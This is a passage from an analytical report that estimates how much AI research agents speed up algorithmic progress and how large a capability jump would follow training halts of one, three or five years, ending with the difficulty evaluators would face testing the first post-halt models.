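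None of the figures in the last table includes the effect of a workforce of AI agents. Some of the recent rates may already reflect help from AI, though, so multiplying them by the agents' full research speed-up could count that help twice.

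## How much AI agents speed up algorithm research when compute is capped

Forethought's eightfold speed-up applies to agents that can do all of AI research, which today's agents cannot. Agents do already write most of developers' code, and in 2026 several organisations tried to measure how much these agents speed up research. The results range from 1.3 to 12 times, mostly because the organisations measured different things.

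### From faster tasks to faster algorithms

Speed on a research task is how quickly someone finishes a given piece of work, such as the code for an experiment. Output per researcher is how much research one person completes in a week, including the work that agents don't help with. The pace of algorithmic progress is the growth rate of S, which depends on experiments as well as people. The research speed-up is an increase in this pace.

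Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the week on coding and similar work, and agents make that work ten times faster. The other 40%, spent choosing ideas and interpreting results, takes as long as before. A week's work now takes 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 of a week, so output per researcher rises 2.2-fold. If compute for experiments stays fixed, and labour and experiments matter equally (an α of one half), research input rises by a factor of √2.2, so algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast.

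Faster coding wouldn't help much more. Even if agents wrote code instantly, output per researcher could rise at most 2.5-fold and the pace of algorithmic progress at most 1.6-fold. For larger gains, agents would have to take over some of the work of choosing experiments and interpreting results.

The cleanest measurement so far is of speed on a single task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts an existing model. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

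This compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task also suits agents unusually well, because every attempt can be scored with a timer. Under a ban on training, researchers would keep the agents they had on the first day, but the comparison suggests they would miss gains like this one from each later model.

### Where agents match skilled researchers

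Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills that AI research requires. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

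AI agents do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to become clear.

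Kinniment and colleagues also report that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, partly because of cost. To time two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, an evaluator would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work. On some tasks no human succeeds, so METR has to estimate how long a successful attempt would take.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Predicting the effects of a halt depends more on the level than on the trend, because frozen agents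 stay at one level, but the level is less certain in METR's data.

Agents do less well in everyday research than on METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours at most, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Results also vary a lot by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on OpenAI's inference systems.

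The gap is wider if the agent has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes. Critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. The first objection could explain much of the gap at 80%, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the rest to reach 80%.

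Research under a low compute cap might suit AI agents better than everyday work at an AI developer does. Much of this research would involve training many small models and comparing their losses, which a computer can score. People would still have to decide which results were likely to matter in a large training run.

### What happened inside the laboratories

Staff surveys give some of the highest figures for acceleration but are the weakest evidence. In one Anthropic system card (a developer's published document about a new model), heavy users of AI reported that their output had increased by a median of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. Participants in a discussion shared by the forum user wunan were sceptical, partly because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

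METR (2026) also reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and its agents could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI expects a smaller speedup in overall progress than in these measures of activity, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

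The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

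The estimated acceleration depends a good deal on which models METR includes, and it falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

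Anthropic's estimates have tended to be a little lower than METR's. In August the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from two later system cards. These figures all come from one company's data, so they support each other less than separate studies would.

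They also describe overall progress, which includes growth in training compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to estimate how much research labour has grown. If better software alone has doubled the overall pace, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of this speedup, or 4- to 9-fold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed to keep up the pace today might be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

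The same reasoning turns METR's range into a range of research speed-ups. Let a be the acceleration in overall progress and m the research speed-up. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, and algorithms used to supply half of overall progress, then

m = 1 + 0.8 × (a − 1) / 0.5

| Overall acceleration, a | Basis | Research speed-up, m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's judgement | 1.5 |
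| 1.4 | Index scores for all developers | 1.6 |
| 2 | METR's central judgement | 2.6 |
| 3 | High end of METR's judgement | 4.2 |

The staff reports provide a rough check. If output per researcher really has risen twelvefold, research should speed up by a factor of about 3.5 with Forethought's labour weight of one half, or 2.3 with the weight of one third that Ho and Whitfill prefer. METR's central judgement implies a factor of 2.6, between the two. But if staff overestimate how much AI helps them, as people did in METR's earlier study, the agreement is partly luck.

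A speed-up of 2.6 is well below Forethought's 8, but it comes from agents that still rely on people to choose most research directions. It is also higher than the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast for 2026, as Mowshowitz notes.

### How much compute a discovery takes

All these measurements come from companies that can run experiments of any size their chips allow. A halt would prevent the largest experiments, and the effect on research would depend partly on how many discoveries require them.

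*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* provides the most direct evidence. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the total compute used for the experiments in the original paper and the capacity of the chips that ran them.

Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. In the earlier example of a low ceiling, one legal run could use 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to the transformer, so a very valuable discovery can require very little compute at first. Later researchers needed much larger runs to find out how valuable the transformer was.

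Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible training compute. Several of these are faster ways to do calculations that give mathematically identical results, so nobody has to train a model to check whether they harm performance. METR found that agents match or beat skilled humans at similar optimisation work. However, these faster methods let the same chips perform more operations, so many of them would raise the physical compute of the first run after training resumes, rather than S.

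According to the study, about half of the innovations would have been possible with a total compute budget equal to that used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible for researchers who never had more than eight H100 chips. The study concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

In some respects this understates what researchers could do under a cap. Scarcity would lead them to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, and a ceiling on each run is looser than a cap on all the experiments behind an innovation. But the study counts only published successes, leaving out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on and most of the later work that confirmed an innovation at scale. It also treats every innovation as equally valuable, but the half that a cap would have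 ruled out could account for much more than half of the progress.

The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations has also grown, by 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) among innovations that took more than a negligible amount. The capacity of the chips involved has grown 2.14-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. They may have done so because discoveries had become harder, or because their employers had bought more chips.

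If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A group of 128 connected chips, the size in Scher and Thiergart's example, could supply that many FLOP in about three months, but it would have only about an eighth of the capacity of 1,000 H100s. According to the study, caps at this level might slow progress. The finding that half of past innovations could have been developed under a strict cap is therefore probably too optimistic for a halt that begins in 2027 or later.

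### What a tenfold cut in research compute would do

A halt that limits only the size of training runs leaves most research compute in place, but a government could also restrict total research compute. In 2026, a simulation based on the AI Futures Project's model estimated that a tenfold cut in a developer's research compute would slow AI progress by a factor of about six (80% interval 3.5 to 8).

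The tenfold cut in compute applies equally to experiments, research agents and final training runs. The simulation measures how long a developer takes to get from one level of capability to another, first with its compute frozen at the old amount and then at a tenth of that. The slowdown depends little on the developer's capability when the cut occurs, though it is closer to fivefold if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding.

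Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. The other important parameter is how strongly that progress responds to experiment compute, which the AI Futures Project estimated by polling AI researchers. Nobody has measured it by taking compute away from a research team, so the sixfold figure partly reflects the opinions of people who are used to having plenty of compute and may underestimate how well they would adapt. However, the simulation treats training as one continuous run, which favours the developer with less compute because it never has to start a new model from scratch.

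Part of the slowdown comes from smaller training runs, which matter less for a halt that has already stopped large ones. It is possible to separate out the effect on research. If N is the slowdown in overall progress and k is the factor by which research output falls, the model implies

N^(1+β) = k × 10^β

because each new algorithm improves only the training compute that a developer spends after discovering it. With N at 6, k is about 4.6 if β is 0.5 and about 3.6 if β is 1. A tenfold cut would therefore reduce research output roughly fourfold. The 80% interval for N allows anything from about 1.2 to 7.

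This implies compute matters more than labour. A fourfold loss from a tenfold cut in compute gives compute a weight of about 0.6, close to Ho and Whitfill's two thirds. In the simulation, labour matters even less as agents become more plentiful, until experiments limit nearly all progress.

METR's assessment seems to conflict with this. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. But a company that keeps adding chips could run short of compute much later than one under a legal limit. The finding makes an early bottleneck less likely in ordinary conditions, but it is weak evidence about research on a fixed or shrinking stock of chips.

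Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding-agent compute a day. A developer that lost nine tenths of its research compute would have to divide the rest between running the agents and testing their ideas.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a milder restriction that would let developers use only 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that imposing this cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their illustrative breakdown, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, so the cap would cut that share to about a quarter of its size. The company could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or study safety. Auditors would have to check that agents working on those projects were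 not also improving algorithms.

### Speed-ups for agents with fixed weights

The following values are for a halt that allows small training runs and freezes the research agents' weights on the first day. Each value compares research by people and agents with research by people alone, using the same compute.

| Case | Research speed-up | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | Recent acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range |
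| Middle | 3 | Agents are slightly more useful than those at Anthropic in October 2026 |
| High | 8 | Agents can do nearly all AI research, and small experiments are informative |

The low value is consistent with the index scores for all developers, which imply 1.6, and with the poor reliability of agents in everyday work at OpenAI and Google. The speed-up could be even lower, because one of METR's alternative analyses puts the overall acceleration at 1.1, which would mean a research speed-up of less than 1.2.

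The middle value is a little above the 2.6 implied by METR's central judgement because a halt would probably begin some months after METR's study, with better agents, and developers could keep improving the software around them. It is not higher mainly because Anthropic may get more out of agents than other developers do, and because its acceleration came during a year when new models kept arriving. Agents that could no longer be trained would keep the speed they had reached but would gain much less afterwards.

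The high value requires a later halt or a sudden improvement in agents' judgement. An eightfold speed-up takes a 64-fold increase in output per researcher if labour has a weight of one half, and a 512-fold increase if the weight is one third. If compute and labour are poor substitutes, with a σ of 0.7, the speed-up can't exceed about fivefold, however many agents there are. The high value therefore depends on Forethought being roughly right about compute as well as about agents.

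Under a ban on all training, the low value is the safest choice, since nobody could test a new training method.

These speed-ups apply to the pace of algorithmic progress before agents contributed much, which in METR's comparison means before October 2025.

Restricting research compute could cancel the speed-up. Under the simulation's central estimate, a five- to sevenfold cut would offset the middle value for the speed-up, and a roughly 20- to 40-fold cut would offset the high value.

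## Estimating the jump: a worked calculation for halts of one, three and five years

The figures below are a worked calculation, not a published forecast. They put the estimates of algorithmic progress and research speed-up into the growth law for software efficiency, S′/S = g · S^φ, and follow the result through to the first large model trained after a halt. The base case assumes that:

- algorithms improved threefold a year before agents contributed much;
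- agents double that pace from the first day of the halt;
- φ stays the same throughout;
- S is the same for runs of every size, so no improvement is scale-dependent;
- every stored improvement works the first time a developer uses it in a large run;
- the first run after resumption uses as much physical compute as the old frontier run (a later step adds hardware).

Threefold is a low starting point, since recent estimates for finished models centre on about tenfold. The lower figure allows for the part of recent progress that came from growing training runs or from AI itself, and it roughly matches the older estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A speed-up of 2 lies between the low and middle values for agents with frozen weights.

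The growth law uses natural logarithms, so a threefold gain per year is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. Doubling that rate gives a g of about 2.2 a year.

### How far software efficiency climbs

Starting from S = 1, the growth law has the solution

S = (1 − φgt)^(−1/φ)

after t years, or S = e^(gt) when φ is zero. With φ at −0.5 and a three-year halt, for example, the bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 2.2 × 3 = 4.3, and squaring it gives 18.

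| Feedback exponent φ | S after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 18 | 42 |
| 0 | 9 | 729 | 59,049 |
| +0.1 | 12 | 47,000 | No finite answer |
| +0.1, slowing towards a limit of 10¹³ | 11 | 5,000 | 40 million |

A φ of −0.5 corresponds to the case where agents never improve, the stock of chips for experiments is fixed, and ideas get harder to find at Forethought's median rate. At a φ of zero, better agents or extra chips exactly make up for the harder ideas. The φ of +0.1 is Forethought's median for developers who can retrain their agents freely.

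For a one-year halt, the three values of the feedback parameter φ give answers within a factor of three of each other, but after three years the answers differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Anyone who expects a short halt can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over φ and concentrate on how fast research is going when the halt begins.

With φ at +0.1, the equation makes S infinite after about 4.6 years, which is impossible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, possibly more. The equation would reach that limit after 4.3 years, but progress would probably slow well before then. The last row of the table accounts for this with *GATE*'s correction for a maximum. The correction cuts the three-year figure from 47,000 to 5,000, even though S is then still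 more than nine orders of magnitude below the limit. It matters less when φ is zero, where it lowers the three-year figure from 729 to about 370.

Feedback could also be stronger than +0.1. Cotra observes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. With a g of 2.2, S would become infinite within a year only if φ were at least 0.45. But Cotra's extrapolation is for a company that keeps training new models, which most versions of a halt would prevent or restrict.

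### Other starting rates and speed-ups

The base rate and the speed-up affect the result only through g, the speed-up multiplied by the logarithm of the base rate. The next table gives S after three years for other values that the evidence supports and for two extreme cases.

| Yearly improvement before agents | Research speed-up | S after 3 years, φ = −0.5 | S after 3 years, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
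| 3 times | 1.5 | 12 | 140 |
| 3 times | 2 | 18 | 729 |
| 3 times | 3 | 35 | 20,000 |
| 3 times | 8 | 200 | 280 billion |
| 6 times | 2 | 41 | 47,000 |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 38 | 32,000 |
| 10 times | 2 | 63 | 1 million |
| 60 times | 2 | 180 | 47 billion |

The numbers in the last column grow quickly because a constant speed-up of 8 fits 24 years of progress at the old rate into three years. Ideas would very likely get harder to find over that much progress, so a large speed-up combined with a φ of zero is implausible unless the agents themselves keep improving. When φ is −0.5, the same changes in the inputs move S only from 12 to 200.

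The 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. One of its subjectively weighted averages across capability levels is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58-fold. That average depends heavily on a few starting points, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that were easy to beat because they used a lot of compute for their level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a better reason to consider rates above 6. Its central estimate rises from 6-fold to about 9-fold a year when it follows the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of those with the highest scores.

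The speed-up is uncertain too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the overall acceleration at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. That is a research speed-up of about 1.2 to 4 by the conversion used earlier. With a base rate of 3, S after three years would then be between 8 and 59 if φ is −0.5, and between 46 and 600,000 if φ is zero.

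The −0.5 column already includes part of the slowdown that occurs when research inputs stop growing, so applying the earlier correction for frozen inputs would count that part twice. The tenfold base rate may already include some help from AI, so it is best combined with a speed-up near the bottom of the range.

### How the ceiling limits the jump

Suppose that S has reached 729 after three years, and that the first run after the halt is the same physical size as the old frontier run. If the halt banned all new training, the jump is 729. If it set a ceiling at the old frontier, the jump is 1, meaning no jump. If it set the ceiling at a hundredth of the old frontier, the best legal model already has 729/100, or about 7.3, times the old model's effective compute, and the jump when the halt ends is 100. Legal models would have passed the old frontier after about two years and one month.

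The formula for the jump simplifies to

jump = (P / F) × (the smaller of S and F / L)

where, as before, F is the physical compute of the old frontier run, L is the legal limit and P is the size of the first full-size run. A fixed ceiling therefore also caps the part of the jump that comes from algorithms. With a ceiling at a hundredth, that part can never exceed 100, however long the halt lasts and however fast the agents work. Any further progress reaches the public during the halt, through legal models that are more capable than the one whose size prompted the ban.

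The 729 figure for a complete ban is useful for comparing the rules, but it isn't a realistic forecast, because agents that can't be retrained or used to test new methods would be unlikely to sustain a φ of zero. The following table uses the value of φ that best suits each kind of halt.

| Kind of halt | φ | Jump after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | −0.5 | 4 | 18 | 42 |
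| Ceiling at 1/100 of the old frontier | 0 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| Ceiling at the old frontier | +0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On these assumptions, the low ceiling gives the largest jump for all three halt lengths. The complete ban comes second, and its figures are probably still too high, because they assume that agents double the pace of research, which they could not sustain without training anything. With a speed-up of 1.5 instead of 2, the ban's three-year figure falls to 12. If agents only matched the old human pace, it would be 7.

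The φ value of zero for the low ceiling is a guess at an average. Feedback would probably be weaker at first, while the research agents were frozen, and stronger once legal models had overtaken them. If φ stayed at −0.5 under this ceiling, legal models would take more than eight years to catch up with the old frontier, and the jump would be the same as under a complete ban.

### Adding hardware

P may be larger than F because factories keep making chips during the halt. The extra chips would multiply the jump under every kind of halt, and would account for all of it if the halt sets a ceiling at the old frontier.

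Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold in each of the previous two years. Growth in compute capacity has since slowed a little, to 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which lists findings up to December 2026. If training budgets stay flat, growth would be much slower, since each dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power every year.

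| What the size of the run keeps pace with | Yearly growth | Hardware factor after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips on a fixed budget | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| The world's compute capacity | 2.6 | 2.6 | 18 | 120 |
| The compute of a leading developer | 4 | 4 | 64 | 1,000 |

The factor of five in earlier examples corresponds to multiplying by about 1.7 each year for three years. Using the middle row of the table changes the three-year jumps from 18, 100 and 1 to about 320, 1,800 and 18.

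The bottom row is unlikely to hold for five years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars. If the old frontier run used 10²⁶ FLOP, a run a thousand times larger would use about 10²⁹, enough for the data-movement delays described in *GATE* to become a problem.

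A halt would remove one of the main reasons for buying training hardware, and developers couldn't catch up quickly once it ended. In an essay on why compute growth is likely to slow, Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using its results. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. A developer who waited for the halt to end before ordering would therefore get the jump's gain from better algorithms at once, but most of its gain from more hardware a year or more later.

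Developers would still buy chips for inference during the halt, but these may be less useful for a single huge training run, because chips differ in memory and in the speed of the connections between them. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as its raw computing power.

On the other hand, a developer can enlarge a run without buying more compute. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. Putting half of its research and development compute into a single run would make the run about five times larger. Epoch AI expects developers to keep training compute growing fast for a year or two by reallocating compute this way, even if their total compute grows more slowly. A hardware factor of about five therefore seems a safe minimum for a company determined to train the largest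 model it can.

### Training the jump in

A new algorithm makes future training more productive but doesn't change what past training achieved. When S reaches 729, the old frontier model's effective compute stays the same. A developer has to train a new model to benefit, and that model's effective compute builds up gradually.

Some economic models of AI overlook this by multiplying all the compute ever spent on training by today's S. That is harmless while training runs follow one another quickly. For a halt it would place the entire jump on a single day, possibly while the ban was still in force. The alternative is to treat effective compute as a stock that training adds to:

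E′ = T × S

E is the effective compute that has gone into the model so far, and T is the physical compute the developer puts into it per year.

Suppose the old frontier run took half a year, and the new one uses the same chips for the same length of time. The new model overtakes the old one after 1/S of the half-year. For a three-year halt, that is about 10 days when φ is −0.5, 6 hours when it is zero and 6 minutes when it is +0.1. The next table shows the new model's effective compute as a multiple of the old one's.

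| Time since the run began | S = 18 | S = 729 | S = 47,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 4 | 260 |
| 1 week | 0.7 | 28 | 1,800 |
| 1 month | 3 | 120 | 7,900 |
| 6 months | 18 | 729 | 47,000 |

Most of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, comes early in the run. With S at 729, the model has covered almost three quarters of the distance from the old frontier to its final level one month into the six-month run. With 18 times the hardware, a run of the same length would pass the old frontier in about 20 minutes instead of 6 hours.

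These times are lower bounds. A model stopped in the middle of training usually performs worse than a smaller model that finished, because developers adjust the learning process towards the end to improve the result. Post-training then adds more time. Developers would also have to assemble the cluster and fix whatever breaks in the first large run in years, which could easily take longer than the crossing.

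A developer might instead continue training the old model, which would start at the old frontier and pass it immediately. The time saved is noticeable after a short halt. If S is only 4, as after one year with φ at −0.5, a fresh run takes about six weeks to reach the old frontier. But a developer can't fit a new model design to weights trained for an old one, so this approach would lose some of the stored improvements.

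The same accounting slightly changes the result for a ceiling at the old frontier. The best legal model on the last day of the halt also took half a year to train. If its developer fixed the algorithms at the start of the run, they were six months out of date by the end, during which S tripled at ninefold growth per year. The next model would then be three times better instead of equal, but the halt did not cause this gap, which is normal between a model and its successor.

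### From effective compute to capability

A 729-fold jump in effective compute is easier to understand when converted to a benchmark score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the paper and the index use different scales. On the paper's scale, ten times more training compute with the same algorithms adds about 0.39 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the index, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points to the index score.

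Epoch AI's scores for individual models give a rough check. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same data, and the largest used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. The largest scores 129 and the smallest 115, a gain of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. But most of that gain came between the small and medium models. From the medium model to the large one, the gain was less than 5 points per tenfold increase, perhaps partly because the largest model had less data than was ideal for its size.

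A second conversion is from effective compute to time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues find that a model's time horizon is proportional to effective compute to the power of 0.454. The mapping from capability scores to horizons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies a power of about 0.62.

| φ | Effective compute after a 3-year halt | Rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index | Growth in time horizon |
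|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18 times | 11 points | 4 to 6 times |
| 0 | 729 times | 26 points | 20 to 60 times |
| +0.1 | 47,000 times | 42 points | 130 to 790 times |

A gain of 11 points is about the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released eight months later. A gain of 26 points is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. A gain of 42 points is the gap between a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 Pro. In the middle row, time horizons would rise from 27 hours, the level of the best public models in late 2026, to between 540 and 1,600 hours, or roughly three to ten months of full-time work.

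The mapping from capability scores to time horizons has held up reasonably well so far. Starting from GPT-5's score and adding the paper's trend of 0.55 units a year until November 2026, it predicts a horizon of about 38 hours. METR measured 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks. That prediction extrapolated across nearly two orders of magnitude of effective compute, whereas the cases above need up to five.

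Whitfill and colleagues found some evidence of diminishing returns: their equation fitted the data slightly better when they let the effect of compute on horizons weaken as compute grows. In their forecast of slower compute growth, this change alone lengthened the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Diminishing returns would affect the upper rows of the conversion less than the last row, where the extrapolation is longest.

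The conversion could also give far too low an estimate, because it assumes that new algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not use reasoning. A forecast based on models without reasoning would have missed more than half of the progress. An invention as important as reasoning could easily appear during a three-year halt, and the first large model trained afterwards would be the first to use it at full scale.

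The number of points per tenfold gain also depends on the base rate, because researchers infer both from the same history. If software improved faster than threefold a year, each tenfold gain in S contributed less to the scores that models achieved. We can avoid the conversion by estimating the share of recent progress that came from software. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year. If it grows 4.5 times a year, software supplied about 42% of progress at a base rate of 3 times a year, and about 60% at 10 times. Three years of software progress at double speed would then equal 2.5 years of recent overall progress in the first case and 3.6 in the second.

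The corresponding values of S are 729 and a million. The dispute therefore changes the estimated jump in effective compute by a factor of more than 1,000, but the estimated jump in capability by less than half. By this method, the table's 26 points, or 1.8 years of progress at the recent pace, are probably somewhat low. Years of progress are a better guide to the jump's practical effect than the multiple of effective compute, which looks more precise and more dramatic than the evidence supports.

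### Which assumptions matter most

The feedback exponent, φ, has the largest effect on the three-year result. Raising φ from −0.5 to +0.1 increases the software gain from 18 to 47,000, or to 5,000 if progress slows as it approaches a limit. φ also determines how much the other inputs matter. Each row of the following table changes only one input from the base case. The jump is for a ban on all new training, except in the row that varies the kind of halt.

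| Input | Range | Jump after 3 years if φ = 0 | Jump after 3 years if φ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement before agents | 3 to 10 times | 729 to 1 million | 18 to 63 |
| Kind of halt | Ceiling at the old frontier to no new training | 1 to 729 | 1 to 18 |
| Research speed-up | 1.5 to 3 | 140 to 20,000 | 12 to 35 |
| Yearly growth in the size of the run | 1.3 to 4 times | 1,600 to 47,000 | 41 to 1,200 |

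If φ is zero, the base rate matters most and hardware least. If φ is −0.5, hardware matters most, changing the jump by a factor of about 30, while the base rate and the speed-up each change it by a factor of about three. Someone who thinks that ideas are quickly getting harder to find therefore has more reason to worry about stored chips than about stored algorithms.

The length of the halt matters as much as any of these inputs. Going from one year to five raises the software gain from 9 to 59,049 if φ is zero, and from 4 to 42 if φ is −0.5. Governments choose the length and kind of halt, but not the other inputs. One kind, a ceiling at the old frontier, removes the algorithm part of the jump whatever the value of φ.

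Two of the assumptions listed at the start are harder to rank. A single scale-dependent discovery comparable to the transformer could make the jump about ten times larger under a low ceiling, but such discoveries have been rare. The assumption that every stored improvement works the first time raises the estimate. If the improvements that failed in the first large run accounted for half of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, a 729-fold gain would shrink to 27-fold and an 18-fold gain to about 4-fold. Developers would recover some of the loss in later models, once they found out what went wrong.

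## Evaluating and overseeing the first models trained after a halt

Evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, usually see capability grow in small steps. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, effective compute takes roughly seven months to grow fourfold. In the last section's example, a half-year training run that starts with S at 729 passes the old frontier's effective compute after six hours, reaches four times that level within a day, and finishes at 729 times. Evaluators would face a model far stronger than any they had tested, and for much of the run it would be changing faster than they could test it.

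### What evaluators lose

Much of what people know about a new model comes from its predecessor. Millions of people have used the older model and its developer knows how it tends to fail, so evaluators can concentrate on what has changed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on this by requiring another full assessment of a later version only if its new capabilities could undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. After a three-year ban on all training, the predecessor would be the frontier model from before the ban. People would know that model very well by then, but the new one would score about 26 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so few of the earlier reasons would carry over.

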